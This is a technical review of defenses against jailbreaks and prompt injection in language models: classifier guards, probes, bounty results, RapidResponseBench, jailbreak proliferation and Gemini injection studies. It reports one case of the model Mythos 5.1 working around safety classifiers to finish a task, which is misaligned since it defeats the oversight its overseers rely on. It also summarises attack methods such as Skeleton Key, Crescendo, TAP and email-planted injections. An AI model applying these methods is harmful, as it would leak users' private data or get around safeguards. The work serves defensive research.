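The input guard scores the whole message at once. The output guard gives a new score after every token, so the system can stop a harmful answer partway. Its training loss is

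L = λ·L_next + Σₜ BCE(y, pₜ)

Here y is 1 if the complete answer is harmful and 0 if it isn't, and pₜ is the guard's prediction after t tokens. BCE, or binary cross-entropy, is small when pₜ is close to y. L_next is the usual next-token prediction loss, weighted by λ and used as a stabilizer.

The prediction changes form during training:

pₜ = (1−ω)·σ(zₜ) + ω·max over j ≤ t of σ(zⱼ)

where σ(zₜ) is the guard's score at token t. Training starts with ω = 0, so each token's score counts separately, and gradually raises ω to 1, so that only the highest score so far counts. This matches how the guard works in use, since one high score ends the answer for good. In a test on 10,000 jailbreak attempts, harmful information appeared before the guard stopped the answer in 1.17% of cases.

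For the human trial, Anthropic invited 405 people to attack a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet guarded by classifiers, and 183 actively took part. They knew how the system was built and could earn up to $15,000 for a jailbreak that worked on ten forbidden questions. They spent an estimated 4,720 hours over two months (90% confidence interval: 3,242 to 7,417). None of their 113 reports showed a jailbreak that got answers to all ten questions with even half the detail of an unguarded model's answers, and none matched the unguarded model's detail on more than five.

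This was a demanding adaptive test, but the prototype refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on Claude.ai. The guards provided most of the protection, since Claude's safety training did little against these attackers. On a sample of the red teamers' prompts, the attack success rate was about 16% for a model without safety training and 14% for one with it. An input guard reduced it to 2%, and adding an output guard as well reduced it to 0.5%.

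Sharma and colleagues then built a cheaper version that covered only chemical weapons, with smaller classifiers, more harmless categories and new thresholds. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), a post about the research, reports that the classifiers lowered the attack success rate from 86% to 4.4% in an automated test with 10,000 prompts. Refusals rose by 0.38 percentage points on a sample of 5,000 real conversations, a change that was not statistically significant. Computing costs rose by 23.7%.

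The low refusal figure and the human trial come from different systems, so neither result shows that a single system could both resist determined attackers and rarely refuse ordinary requests. The refusal rate also depends on the subject matter. When Sharma and colleagues applied the improved method to the broader constitution from the human trial, the resulting system refused about 1.74% of ordinary traffic.

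Anthropic then let the public attack a version of Claude protected by classifiers for a week in February 2025. The 339 people who got Claude to answer at least one of eight chemical-weapons questions spent about 3,700 hours in total on the attempt. No one got answers to all eight in the first five days, but four people had by the end of the week, one of them with a universal jailbreak. Participants had an automatic grader that told them when an answer was good enough, which a real attacker wouldn't have, and Anthropic didn't change the classifiers during the week.

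### The 2026 redesign

Further testing showed that attackers could disguise requests and answers so that neither looked harmful when a classifier screened it without the other. The disguises also made the model less capable. One lowered Claude Opus 4's accuracy on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, from 74% to 49%, and another lowered it to 32%. An attacker who gets past the classifiers this way may therefore get worse answers.

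*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) replaces the separate input and output classifiers with an "exchange classifier", which reads the answer together with the request. This takes 50% more compute because a larger model must read every answer. To reduce the compute, the paper adds a smaller classifier that reads everything first and sends about 10% of traffic to the larger one. Many false alarms are acceptable at this first stage because a flagged exchange gets a second check instead of a refusal.

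The final design replaces the smaller guard with a linear probe, which reads the answering model's activations:

sₜ = σ(w·aₜ + b)

The vector aₜ contains the activations from all layers at token t, and w and b are learned during training. The model already computes aₜ to write its answer, so the probe adds almost no computation. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a probe on a 27-billion-parameter model needs about 377,000 operations per token, compared with about 8 billion for a separate guard model with 4 billion parameters.

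The probe is harder to train than it looks. Each label covers a whole exchange, but a harmful exchange often begins innocently, and ordinary training would push the probe to score that opening as suspicious. The researchers therefore average the probe's raw scores over 16 tokens, giving z̄ₜ, and weight the loss at each token by

exp(z̄ₜ) / Σⱼ exp(z̄ⱼ)

Tokens that the probe scores as harmless get little weight, so a low score on an innocent opening adds almost no penalty. A confident false alarm in a harmless exchange gets a large weight and a large penalty.

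When the probe's score is high enough, the larger guard also scores the exchange. The system then combines their raw scores, weighting the probe 0.55 and the guard 0.45. The combination did better than either alone on a fixed set of jailbreaks, apparently because the two make different mistakes.

Cunningham and colleagues compared the designs in a series of bounty programs. They counted a jailbreak as high-risk if it got the model to answer more than five of eight questions with at least half as much detail as an unguarded model would give.

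| Design | Cost relative to separate guards | High-risk jailbreaks | Jailbreaks per 1,000 attempts | Real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output guards | 100% | 13 in 695,000 attempts | 0.019 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150% | 2 in 226,000 | 0.009 | 0.038% |
| Small guard, then large guard | 28% | 5 in 569,000 | 0.009 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then probe and guard | 3.5% | 1 in 198,000 | 0.005 | 0.050% |

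The saving in cost is enormous. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* puts the added computing at roughly 1%, compared with 23.7% for the 2025 version.

The evidence for better security is weaker because the counts are small. At the old design's rate, 198,000 attempts would have produced about four high-risk jailbreaks, so finding only one could easily be luck. The three newer designs together had 8 in about 993,000 attempts, compared with about 19 expected at the old rate. That is better evidence that reading the whole exchange helps, although the questions, rewards and guarded models also changed between programs.

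Red teamers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the final design, and none found a jailbreak that got the model to answer all eight questions. No one in the bounty program for the two-stage design found one either, but experts outside the program found universal jailbreaks for it, using automated tools and considerable effort.

Anthropic also describes the refusal rate as 87% lower than before, comparing 0.05% with the 0.38% from 2025. These figures measure different things, since the 2025 figure is an increase in refusals on a small sample and the newer one is the share of a month's traffic that the guards flagged. Cunningham and colleagues' own version of the older design refused 0.073% of traffic, and against that baseline the reduction is about a third. The final design also refused slightly more than the two designs before it.

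### Guards on released models

These refusal rates are low partly because the guards cover a narrow set of weapons questions. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, its guards covered cybersecurity, most of biology and chemistry, and attempts to copy the model's abilities. On average, they activated in less than 5% of sessions. This figure isn't directly comparable with the 0.05% figure because a session can contain many messages. Anthropic acknowledged that guards this cautious would sometimes catch harmless requests. To soften the effect, the system sent flagged requests to a less capable model instead of refusing them.

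An outside bounty program found no universal jailbreak for Fable 5's cybersecurity guards in over 1,000 hours. Outside testing organizations hadn't found one for long agent tasks either, although the UK's AI Security Institute had made progress toward one in a short test. Days later, the US government imposed export controls on the model, and Anthropic suspended it until July 1, according to the company's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). UC Today's *Anthropic Restores Fable 5 and Mythos* attributes the suspension to Amazon researchers finding a way past the guards.

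Because the guard is separate, Anthropic's next change didn't require a new version of Fable 5. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Anthropic, 2026) describes how the company rewrote the biology constitution with expert advice, generated new training data and retrained the guard. The work took several weeks. In Anthropic's tests, biology requests then went to the weaker model about 85% less often. The guard still blocks some requests that are very probably harmless, because Anthropic leaves a safety margin around the dangerous ones.

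The margin can grow as a model becomes more capable. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 reports a wider margin for cybersecurity because the new model is more skilled in that area. Its safeguards caused fewer false alarms than Fable 5's did at launch, but were still more likely to activate than Claude Opus 5's. Anthropic had found no evidence of a critical-severity jailbreak.

Anthropic first gave Fable 5 some safeguards that users couldn't see, then decided this was a mistake. But the company says visible safeguards are easier to work around, so keeping them robust means accepting more false alarms for a while. The blogger thezvi quotes its statement in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*.

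OpenAI likewise combines trained refusals, guards and later review of traffic. For GPT-5.6, it added guards that read activations. For GPT-6 Astra, it put more work into training the model itself. On OpenAI's cybersecurity jailbreak tests, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Better refusals still protect the system when an attack gets past the guard.

### The limits of a separate guard

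A guard doesn't alter the answering model, so it can't damage the answers it lets through. It also lets a developer offer the same model with different safeguards for different users. Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, for example, have identical weights, but vetted Mythos users get more permissive safeguards. However, the model keeps any weaknesses it had, and anyone who can run it without the guard can exploit them.

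A probe is less independent of the model it monitors, because its weights are fitted to that model's activations. A developer who retrains the model will probably have to retrain the probe too.

A classifier can assess only the text it receives. If an attacker spreads a project over many innocent-looking conversations, a classifier that screens them one at a time may not flag any of them. Anthropic now keeps traffic from its most capable models for 30 days, partly to find attacks that span many requests. Planted instructions are also hard to classify unless the classifier receives the user's request as well. The section on prompt injection covers classifiers tested on Gemini.

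Inan and colleagues warn that an attacker might target Llama Guard itself by putting instructions in the text it screens, because it is also a language model. A later section covers adaptive attacks on detectors of this kind.

An accurate classifier can still fail because of the software around it or the model it guards. During the two-month human trial of Constitutional Classifiers, one apparent universal jailbreak turned out to be a bug that let users receive up to 128 more tokens after the output classifier had flagged an answer. While monitoring its internal use of Mythos 5.1, Anthropic found rare cases in which the model worked around safety classifiers to finish a user's task.

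## How many attack examples each defense needs

When a new jailbreak appears, an operator may have only one or two examples of it. If a defense needs thousands, the operator has to wait for more attacks or generate them.

The most direct evidence on how many attack examples each defense needs comes from RapidResponseBench, a benchmark that Peng and colleagues released in 2024. They gave five defenses the same few successful jailbreaks and measured how often new jailbreak attempts still worked.

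### Six attacks and their altered versions

The benchmark covers six kinds of jailbreak. For each kind, Peng and colleagues disguised 100 requests from AdvBench to make a pool of examples for the defenses to learn from, and another 100 for the in-distribution test. For the out-of-distribution test, they used a third set of 100 requests and also changed the disguise.

| Attack | Disguise | Change in the out-of-distribution test |
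|---|---|---|
| PAIR | A second model keeps rewriting the request | Misspellings, translated words and random characters |
| ReNeLLM | A table or program for the model to complete | A paragraph to complete instead |
| Skeleton Key | A plea to add warnings instead of refusing | A further demand about how the answer begins |
| Many-shot jailbreaking | Many examples of harmful compliance | More examples |
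| Crescendo | A conversation that approaches the topic gradually | The user's messages in code |
| Cipher | A request in code | A different code |

Some changes are much larger than others. A longer list of examples looks much like a shorter one, but a guard that detects one code may miss another entirely.

The targets were GPT-4o, Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B, each behind Llama Guard 2, a newer version of the input guard described in the previous section. A judge model classified answers as harmful or not. Peng and colleagues measured over-refusal on ordinary questions from WildChat.

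The guard blocked every ordinary version of many-shot jailbreaking because the harmful examples were visible in the prompt. To make the attack qualify for the benchmark, Peng and colleagues added a note to each example labeling it as safe, which got the attack past the guard. A defense can easily learn to spot an attack that carries the same note every time, so this part of the test is probably easier than it looks.

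### Five defenses

Two of the defenses use Llama Guard 2. One fine-tunes it on jailbreaks labeled as harmful and an equal number of ordinary prompts. Peng and colleagues then set its threshold so that the system refused as many prompts as before. The other defense leaves the weights unchanged and, for each message, adds the five most similar stored jailbreaks to the guard's prompt.

Two more defenses use simpler filters. In the first, Claude 3.5 Sonnet has five tries per jailbreak to write a regular expression (a text-matching pattern) that matches the jailbreak but none of a set of harmless prompts. The system blocks any message that matches any of these patterns. In the second, a logistic regression, a statistical classifier, learns to separate the embeddings of jailbreaks from those of harmless prompts. Each harmless prompt counts five times as much as a jailbreak, which discourages false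 alarms.

Only the fifth defense acts on the model that answers the user. For each jailbreak, Claude 3.5 Sonnet writes a short reminder to place after the user's message and revises it until the answering model resists the jailbreak but still answers a harmless prompt. When a new message arrives, the system finds the most similar jailbreak and adds its reminder.

### Turning one jailbreak into a thousand

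All five defenses also use new jailbreaks generated from observed ones, a method called jailbreak proliferation. Peng and colleagues show Llama 3.1 70B one observed jailbreak and a different harmful request, then ask it to summarize the jailbreak's strategy and write a new jailbreak that applies that strategy to the request. They also write the opening of its reply to keep it from refusing. They repeat this 1,000 times for each kind of attack, spreading the attempts evenly over many requests.

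In the bookshop example, the model would read the role-play attack on one novel and note that it works by giving the assistant a character with no reason to keep secrets. It would then write a similar role-play for each of the other novels in the shop.

Many of the variants are poor copies. One, based on Skeleton Key, was meant to be a dangerous request but became a question about how to build a warning signal for a local emergency. The defenses apparently also learned from such failures, labeled "harmful".

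An operator has to catch only one example of each attack, but the training set is much larger. With one observed example of each attack, the fine-tuned guard trained on about 6,000 jailbreaks and as many harmless prompts, thousands of times more than the operator had to catch.

### Results with one example of each attack

The fine-tuned guard did best on both tests. It cut the average ASR by 99.6% (more than 240-fold) in-distribution and by 93.6% (more than 15-fold) out-of-distribution. An attacker who altered the disguise therefore kept 6.4% of the original success rate, about 16 times the 0.4% that remained in-distribution.

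Regular expressions also cut the in-distribution ASR more than 15-fold. Because they match strings, they lost far more of their effect when the disguise changed, as expected. The embedding classifier did too. The guard with five jailbreaks in its prompt was weaker than regular expressions on familiar attacks but lost less of its effect on altered ones. The reminders sometimes worked better on altered attacks than on the originals.

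Most defenses improved with more examples. Peng and colleagues tested the fine-tuned guard with up to 25 examples per attack, and it reduced attack success more than the other defenses did for any given number of examples.

The fine-tuned guard's lead is fairly convincing because it was the only defense whose threshold Peng and colleagues matched to the original refusal rate. The other four had no such limit on refusing ordinary messages, yet they stopped fewer attacks. But the fine-tuned guard also had an advantage because its harmless training prompts came from WildChat, as did the prompts in the refusal test. The researchers acknowledge that some of its low refusal rate may come from learning what WildChat prompts look like.

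### What the variants add

Peng and colleagues also tested 0 to 1,000 variants while keeping to one observed example of each attack. The fine-tuned guard's ASR, averaged over both tests, fell from about 12% without variants to about 1.3% with 1,000. They repeated whatever jailbreaks they had until the dataset reached full size, so the amount of training was the same throughout and the improvement must have come from variety.

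These figures also give a rough estimate of the single example's effect by itself. If the undefended ASR was similar on the two tests, it must have been about 40%. Training on the same jailbreak repeatedly would then have stopped about two thirds of the successful attacks, and using the variants would have stopped about nine tenths of the rest.

Variants helped the other defenses less. They roughly halved the ASR for regular expressions and the embedding classifier. Without any variants, the reminders did better than both regular expressions and the fine-tuned guard, but adding variants barely improved the reminders.

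A plausible reason for this difference is that training a guard on one jailbreak doesn't establish which part of the attack matters. In the bookshop example, the guard might learn to block the novel's title or the name of the character in the game. Training it on variants about other novels rules out both mistakes. A reminder to think carefully about what the user is really asking already applies to every novel, so more examples of the attack don't improve it.

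The number of variants mattered more than the quality of the model generating them. Replacing the weakest model (8 billion parameters) with the strongest (405 billion) cut the attack success rate against the fine-tuned guard by about 40%, though the improvement wasn't steady from one model to the next. The change made little difference to the other defenses.

### What the benchmark leaves out

RapidResponseBench mostly tests guards. None of its defenses fine-tunes the answering model or shows it demonstrations of refusals, and the guards are trained on labeled attacks instead of attacks paired with corrected answers. A developer therefore can't use the results to determine how many examples in-context defense or adversarial fine-tuning would need.

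The closest comparison between in-context demonstrations and fine-tuning is between two versions of Llama Guard 2 that used the same set of jailbreaks. The fine-tuned version performed better, but it trained on all the jailbreaks, while the other version had five in its prompt at a time. This shows that fine-tuning can use more data, which is a practical advantage, but not that it gets more out of each example.

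The operator also has to catch the first example of an attack. Peng and colleagues assume that the operator can find harmful answers after sending them, for instance through a slow review of past conversations. They point out that responding quickly is a poor strategy when a single answer could cause great harm. It is better suited to cases where an attacker needs many answers over a long period, or where people try a new jailbreak on minor mischief before anyone uses it for something worse.

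### Guards that keep learning

Several later studies follow guards over months or through a series of new attacks. In the most favorable case, the guard needed no new labels. For *JailbreaksOverTime*, Piet, Chow and colleagues (2025) collected 3,900 jailbreaks and 19,650 harmless prompts dated February to December 2023. A detector trained on the first month's data missed 0.2% of jailbreaks at first and 5.5% nine months later.

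They then retrained the detector every week on its own verdicts, treating each one as correct. At a false positive rate of 0.1%, this cut the share of missed jailbreaks from 4% to 0.3%. Retraining this way worked as well as having people label every earlier message.

Self-training works when attacks change gradually. Suppose the bookshop's customers begin to vary their game of make-believe. The guard still recognizes this week's version, and training on the new wording prepares it for next week's. But the guard would label a completely unfamiliar attack "harmless", and retraining on that label would reinforce the mistake. Piet and colleagues found that self-training fails on completely new attacks.

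The test was also quite easy. It drew many of its jailbreaks from a website where users voted for their favorites, and it used popular ones more often, so the same templates must have come up repeatedly. It also assumed that attackers didn't try to evade the detector.

For unfamiliar attacks, they built a second detector that needs no training. It separates a suspicious prompt into the disguise and the request, puts the disguise around other requests known to be harmful, and checks whether the model answers them. The detector missed 4.1% of jailbreaks at a false positive rate of 1%, so it was worse overall, but it found some new attacks that the first detector missed. An operator could use it to find the first example that Peng and colleagues' defenses need.

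*AdaptiveGuard* (Yang, Fu and colleagues, 2025) flags possible new attacks by measuring how far each message lies from the guard's original training data. A message that is far enough away triggers a small update to the guard's weights. The guard, built on the tiny GPT-2 model, reached its best performance on a new attack after a median of two update steps, compared with four for Llama Guard. The slowest attack to learn took 38 steps.

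*Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (Ming, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that the Chinese security company Sangfor has used on its own guard since April 2026. The system resembles proliferation but uses more examples and more checking. When staff confirm a new threat, they collect at least 30 examples of it. Several language models then write about 4,000 training samples, half of them harmless, and a further step checks the labels. The system keeps the samples that the current guard classifies wrongly or with low confidence, plus some of the easy ones. It then retrains the guard, which has 1.7 billion parameters, on all the samples kept so far.

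An update takes 16 to 24 hours, including about two hours of human work. Sangfor's staff used to need 40 to 90 hours. The table gives F1 scores, which combine precision and recall and reach 100 for a perfect guard.

| New threat | Before its update | After its update | AdaptiveGuard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requests in classical Chinese | 72.7 | 96.7 | 93.6 |
| Misinformation about territory | 24.6 | 99.0 | 18.8 |
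| Misinformation about physical harm | 70.0 | 99.2 | 70.1 |
| Help with gambling | 60.0 | 98.6 | 86.4 |
| Role-play | 87.3 | 98.4 | 94.5 |
| Requests in mathematical notation | 68.7 | 97.0 | 92.5 |

AdaptiveGuard did reasonably well on the three jailbreak techniques but failed on both kinds of misinformation. Misinformation messages look like ordinary text, so its detector never flagged them, and AdaptiveGuard didn't get even a first example to train on.

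Examples of one threat did little to improve the guard's score on others. After five updates, two of them for other jailbreak techniques, its score on jailbreaks written in mathematical notation had risen only from 58.0 to 68.7. One update for that technique then raised it to 97.0. Developers should therefore count examples separately for each kind of attack, because a large collection of role-play jailbreaks won't make up for having none written in code.

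The role-play threat shows why attack examples alone aren't enough. The original guard caught 97.4% of harmful role-play, but it also blocked 66.9% of harmless role-play. After training on a selection of the new samples, it caught 97.7% of the harmful role-play and blocked only 1.7% of the harmless. The guard had needed examples of harmless role-play, such as children at the bookshop asking for pirate stories, far more than it needed attacks.

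The choice of samples also mattered. For gambling, the guard scored 98.6 after training on 2,740 of the 4,000 new samples and 97.3 after training on all of them. When Ming and colleagues kept only the samples that were difficult for the previous guard, the score was 90.1.

Sangfor's system dealt with 14 of 15 new threats in two months. The exception was an attack in a language that the models writing the samples handled poorly, a problem that limits any form of proliferation. Some of the researchers work for Sangfor, and the main tests use the company's traffic, but the updated guard also scored between 92 and 97 on three sets of attacks reproduced from other researchers' work. The threshold of 30 examples is the company's working rule, and the study didn't test whether fewer would be enough.

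### Prompts fill up sooner than weights

The best evidence on how many examples the answering model needs comes from a study of ordinary helpfulness. In *Is In-Context Learning Sufficient for Instruction Following in LLMs?*, Zhao, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2024) tested two models with no assistant training, Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B. They gave each model between 3 and 4,000 examples of good answers, either in the prompt (as many as would fit) or as fine-tuning data. They graded its answers on MT-Bench, which has a follow-up for every question.

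When the attack examples were in the prompt, scores on the first question improved with 3, 10 and 20 examples and leveled off by about 30. Llama's scores fell slightly with more than 100.

Fine-tuning kept improving with more examples, but it needed far more of them on Llama than on Mistral to match in-context demonstrations. On Mistral, the two methods were about equal up to 50 examples, after which fine-tuning did better. On Llama, in-context demonstrations did better between 3 and 30 examples, and fine-tuning needed 2,000 or more to match the best result they had reached with 20 or 30.

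The result was different for follow-up questions, where fine-tuning improved the answers even though its examples contained no follow-ups. Examples in the prompt made the answers worse, eventually worse than with no examples at all. Zhao and colleagues suggest that the model copied the form of the examples too closely. Examples that included a follow-up did help. On Llama, adding three of these to the original three raised the follow-up score from 5.31 to 6.43 out of 10.

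This could matter for refusals, because a determined customer usually sends more than one message. Each demonstration in the original in-context defense shows one request and one refusal. If refusals work like other answers, a developer should include a few demonstrations in which the user argues and the assistant refuses again.

Choosing examples well mattered more than using many of them. Zhao and colleagues tried 100 candidates as a fourth example and kept the best. This raised Llama's MT-Bench score from 6.95 to 7.61, about as high as it had reached with any number of random examples. Adding two more examples chosen the same way raised the score by only 0.20. Since they chose the examples by their effect on MT-Bench, part of the gain may be specific to that test. The improvement was less consistent on a second benchmark.

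On Llama, showing only the questions from three examples lowered the score from 6.25 to 4.48, while showing only the answers raised it to 6.83, nearly as high as complete examples. With six examples, pairing each answer with the wrong question lowered the score to 2.13.

This suggests that putting recorded red-team attacks in a prompt without corrected answers helps little and may do harm. It also fits the earlier concern that a prompt full of refusals makes a model refuse more in general without helping it recognize harmful requests.

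Zhao and colleagues note that none of these results measure safety. Their models were also learning to be assistants from scratch, whereas a developer with red-team data usually starts from a model that already refuses most harmful requests. Refusing is a much simpler skill than answering well, so adding demonstrations might stop helping even before 30. The theoretical bound described earlier also suggests this, since it requires only a handful. The leveling off is a good reason to retrieve a few relevant attacks for each message, as Safety Context Retrieval does, instead of filling a long prompt with hundreds.

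### Repairing a model with one refusal

A single example can be enough for fine-tuning too, when the goal is to restore safety training that other fine-tuning has damaged. Companies that rent out models often let customers fine-tune them, which can destroy the safety training by accident or on purpose. In *Safety at One Shot*, Zhang, He and colleagues (2026) damaged several models by fine-tuning them on 100 harmful questions and answers, then fine-tuned them again on one plain refusal, repeated ten times. The table gives the share of plain harmful requests that each model answered.

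| Model | Original | After the damage | After one refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.5% | 95.5% | 0.0% |
| Mistral 7B | 23.6% | 98.5% | 16.4% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 12.1% | 98.8% | 10.0% |

The repair took a minute or two of computing on Llama 2 7B and hardly affected the model's other abilities. It also worked on GPT-4.1 with ten examples, the minimum OpenAI's fine-tuning service accepts. Adding more refusals barely improved the open models' safety and made them noticeably worse at the task the customer had trained them for.

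An algorithm chose the refusal from 256 candidates by how well it restored the original behavior on harmful requests without undoing the customer's training. Refusals of vague requests for help with something harmful worked best, cutting the share of harmful requests that a damaged Llama 2 answered from 95.2% to between 0% and 0.3%. Refusals on specific topics also repaired most of the damage, leaving the rate between 0.6% and 16.4%, with malware the worst.

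Zhang and colleagues explain this by looking at the gradient, the change to the weights that an example calls for. Within each layer the gradient is a matrix, which one can break into separate directions with strengths σ₁ ≥ σ₂ ≥ … The share of the gradient that lies in the k strongest directions is

(σ₁² + … + σₖ²) / (σ₁² + σ₂² + …)

With k = 20, this was between 86% and 95% for the four open models. Training on the refusal therefore changes the model in only a few directions, and Zhang and colleagues found that these are nearly opposite to the directions of the harmful training.

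That measurement is not very surprising. In any one weight matrix, the gradient of a single example can't have more directions than the example has tokens, so a short refusal will always have few. Their comparison of the main directions for one refusal with those for all 256 together is more informative. The overlap was 0.75 to 0.94, where 1 would be complete. If most refusals push the model the same way, one can substitute for the rest.

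This is encouraging for a developer whose model has lost its safety training, but it has little bearing on most red-team data. The researchers tested plain requests, and the repair mainly restored what the model could do before. Mistral still answered 16.4% of harmful requests after the repair. A jailbreak works on a model whose safety training is intact, so the model has to learn something new to resist it. If careless fine-tuning had made the bookshop's assistant give away endings to anyone who asked, training it on one refusal might well fix that, but the customer with the game of make-believe would probably still get the murderer's name.

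## The defenses compared on prompt injection

Most of the results so far concern jailbreaks, where the model should usually refuse. In a prompt injection, it should instead ignore the planted instruction and carry out the user's request.

Researchers have rarely tried all three defenses on the same task. The main exception is Shi and colleagues' 2025 study of Gemini, which tested demonstrations, classifiers and fine-tuning against the same automated attacks.

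### A planted email or calendar entry

In this study, Gemini acts as an assistant that can read its user's email and calendar and send email. Earlier in the conversation, the user has mentioned something private, such as a passport number. The user then makes an ordinary request that requires Gemini to read an email or calendar entry containing the attacker's text. The attack succeeds if Gemini emails the private information to the attacker.

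The attacker controls only the planted text and doesn't know what the user has said, so a useful injection has to work in many different conversations. Shi and colleagues took the best injection that each attack method found and measured how often it worked on 500 test examples.

Google's technical report on its next model, *Gemini 2.5* (2025), describes the same attacks. In Actor-Critic, a language model proposes an injection, measures how likely Gemini is to obey it, and revises it to raise that probability. Beam Search starts with a direct request to email the information and looks for random tokens that make Gemini comply. TAP (Tree of Attacks with Pruning) also uses a model to write persuasive text, but it tries several lines of attack at once and drops the weak ones. TAP needs only Gemini's written output, not the probabilities behind it, so it would be the easiest for an outsider to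 run.

### Demonstrations on Gemini 2.0

A demonstration for prompt injection has to show the model ignoring a planted instruction, whereas the original in-context defense shows it refusing harmful requests. Suppose the bookshop's assistant also handles the shop's mail and receives a message, supposedly from a publisher, with an instruction to send out the customer list. The demonstration would contain a similar message, followed by a reply that summarizes it without sending anything.

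The demonstrations can also include ordinary mail. *In-Context Defense in Computer Agents* (2025) describes a defense for agents that operate a computer. The defense adds examples of deceptive content, such as pop-up windows, to the agent's history. It also adds examples with no attack, so that the agent doesn't treat everything as suspicious.

The table gives the ASR on Gemini 2.0 with demonstrations in the prompt, when the injection was planted in a calendar entry.

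| Attack | Static | Adaptive |
|---|---|---|
| TAP | 67.6% | 98.4% |
| Actor-Critic | 46.2% | 59.8% |
| Beam Search | 34.4% | 66.6% |

Even the static results are poor. When the attacks could search against the defended model, TAP succeeded on 492 of the 500 examples and Beam Search's success rate nearly doubled.

Some of the protection against static attacks may have come from simply adding text to the prompt, rather than from what the demonstrations taught. Beam Search and Actor-Critic both tailor their injections to the prompt they are run on, so adding any text to that prompt could make the injections less effective. Beam Search should be the most sensitive to this because it relies on odd strings of tokens. It had the lowest static ASR and the largest increase once it could adapt, which is consistent with this explanation. A test with harmless examples of the same length would show whether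 the explanation is correct.

### A warning and two classifiers

Shi and colleagues also tried a written warning about planted instructions. It protected Gemini 2.0 better than the demonstrations did, although it contains no red-team data. A developer who wants to put attack examples in a prompt should therefore first check whether a sentence or two of plain instructions protects the model better.

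For the third route, the study used two classifiers, each a language model with written instructions for spotting an attack. Neither was trained on recorded attacks, so the results test the idea of a separate guard but don't show how much a guard could learn from red-team data. In announcing the study, Google DeepMind (2025) reported that the simple defenses it tried first did well against static attacks and much worse against adaptive ones.

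Later studies suggest that trained guards also have trouble with injections, for a reason that more training data may not fix. *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections* (2026) tested two versions of Prompt Guard, Meta's injection classifier, on 8,400 emails. The emails came in pairs with the same professional text except for one clause, which asserted authority in one email and was neutral in the other. Neither email contained the stock phrases that such classifiers learn to detect. The score was the probability that the classifier ranked a random authority-asserting email above a random neutral one, so guessing would give 0.5. Prompt Guard scored 0.43 and Prompt Guard 2 scored 0.59.

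A better classifier might not do much better if its only input is the email. An instruction in the email to send a document is an attack if the user asked the agent only to read the mail, but it may be part of the job if the user asked the agent to deal with whatever the mail requires. At the bookshop, a real publisher might well write to ask for last month's sales figures. A guard can classify that message correctly only if it also has the owner's instructions to the assistant.

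Guards built for jailbreaks seem even less suitable. *INFUSE* (2026), a benchmark with 40 long agent tasks and 56 attack scenarios, found that safety classifiers designed for chat transferred poorly to instructions planted in an agent's environment. This is unsurprising because planted instructions often look harmless.

Checking a system's outputs may be easier than checking its inputs. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) tested defenses against an automated attacker that tried to extract protected information for up to 500 rounds. Every defense that relied on the model eventually failed, and the strongest held for 247 to 277 rounds. With an output filter, nothing leaked in 15,000 attacks. However, the attacks came directly from the user rather than from a planted document, and such a filter is much simpler to build when the operator knows exactly which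 information must not leak.

### Fine-tuning Gemini 2.5

Shi and colleagues fine-tuned Gemini 2.5 on successful injections, each paired with a safe answer that Gemini had written when its prompt included a warning. They removed the warning from the prompts used for training, much as in context distillation.

The method can't include an injection in the training set if it succeeds every time despite the warning, because the model never gives a safe answer to train on. The strongest attacks are the most likely to be excluded for this reason.

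*RAISED* (2026) describes a different source of answers, the model's own next-token probabilities on a clean version of the material, without the injection. The developer records these probabilities, then trains the model to give the same ones when the injection is present. If c is the clean material and c′ is the same material plus an injection, training reduces the difference between p₀(y | c) and p_θ(y | c′), where p₀ is the original model. This method avoids the gap because a clean version exists for every attack the developer has planted, however persuasive the attack is. Like the Gemini method, it trains the model on its own behavior instead of somebody else's text.

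Google tested the fine-tuned Gemini 2.5 with adaptive attacks on the calendar task, which the training data hadn't included. The table shows those results next to the results of adaptive attacks on Gemini 2.0 with demonstrations.

| Attack | Gemini 2.0 with demonstrations | Gemini 2.5 with adversarial fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| TAP | 98.4% | 94.6% |
| Actor-Critic | 59.8% | 59.6% |
| Beam Search | 66.6% | 0% |

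The two defended models differ by only one example out of 500 against Actor-Critic, and both gave away the private information nearly every time against TAP. Fine-tuning looks far better only against Beam Search, which depends on random tokens. The R2D2 model likewise resisted strings of characters far better than ordinary persuasive text.

The columns compare two different models as well as two defenses, so they don't show that demonstrations and fine-tuning are equally good against TAP and Actor-Critic. Fine-tuning did more than the table suggests if Gemini 2.5 without adversarial fine-tuning would have been easier to attack than Gemini 2.0, and less if it would have been harder. In the second case, some of the improvement against Beam Search may have come from the newer model.

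Undefended models vary a good deal in how well they resist prompt injection. *Gemini 2.5* reports that Gemini 2.0 Flash resisted Actor-Critic and Beam Search better than Gemini 1.5 Flash did. It also reports that the smaller Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite had lower attack success rates than Gemini 2.0 Flash under Actor-Critic and TAP, but attributes this to the smaller model's lower capability. A model that can't reliably look up a passport number and email it to someone will often fail to complete an attack that requires this, however it was trained.

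Fine-tuning looks much more effective in the static test, where the ASR on a fixed set of attacks fell from 92% to 18%. TAP could still find an injection that worked 94.6% of the time, so the static result alone would mislead a reader into thinking that Google had mostly solved the problem.

The defense improved considerably, to an ASR of 6.2%, when Shi and colleagues put the written warning back in the fine-tuned model's prompt. The warning evidently still helped after fine-tuning on answers written under a warning, whereas *When Context Returns* found that a model can perform worse when its original prompt comes back. Shi and colleagues' result is also the best argument in their study for combining prompting with fine-tuning, since neither had to stop every attack alone.

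### Thousands of copies of one attack

The adaptive results may have been disappointing partly because the training attacks were too alike. Google's study doesn't isolate this factor, but a small experiment in *PIPETTE* (2026) comes close. Zorz (2026) reports on the experiment in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection thousands*.

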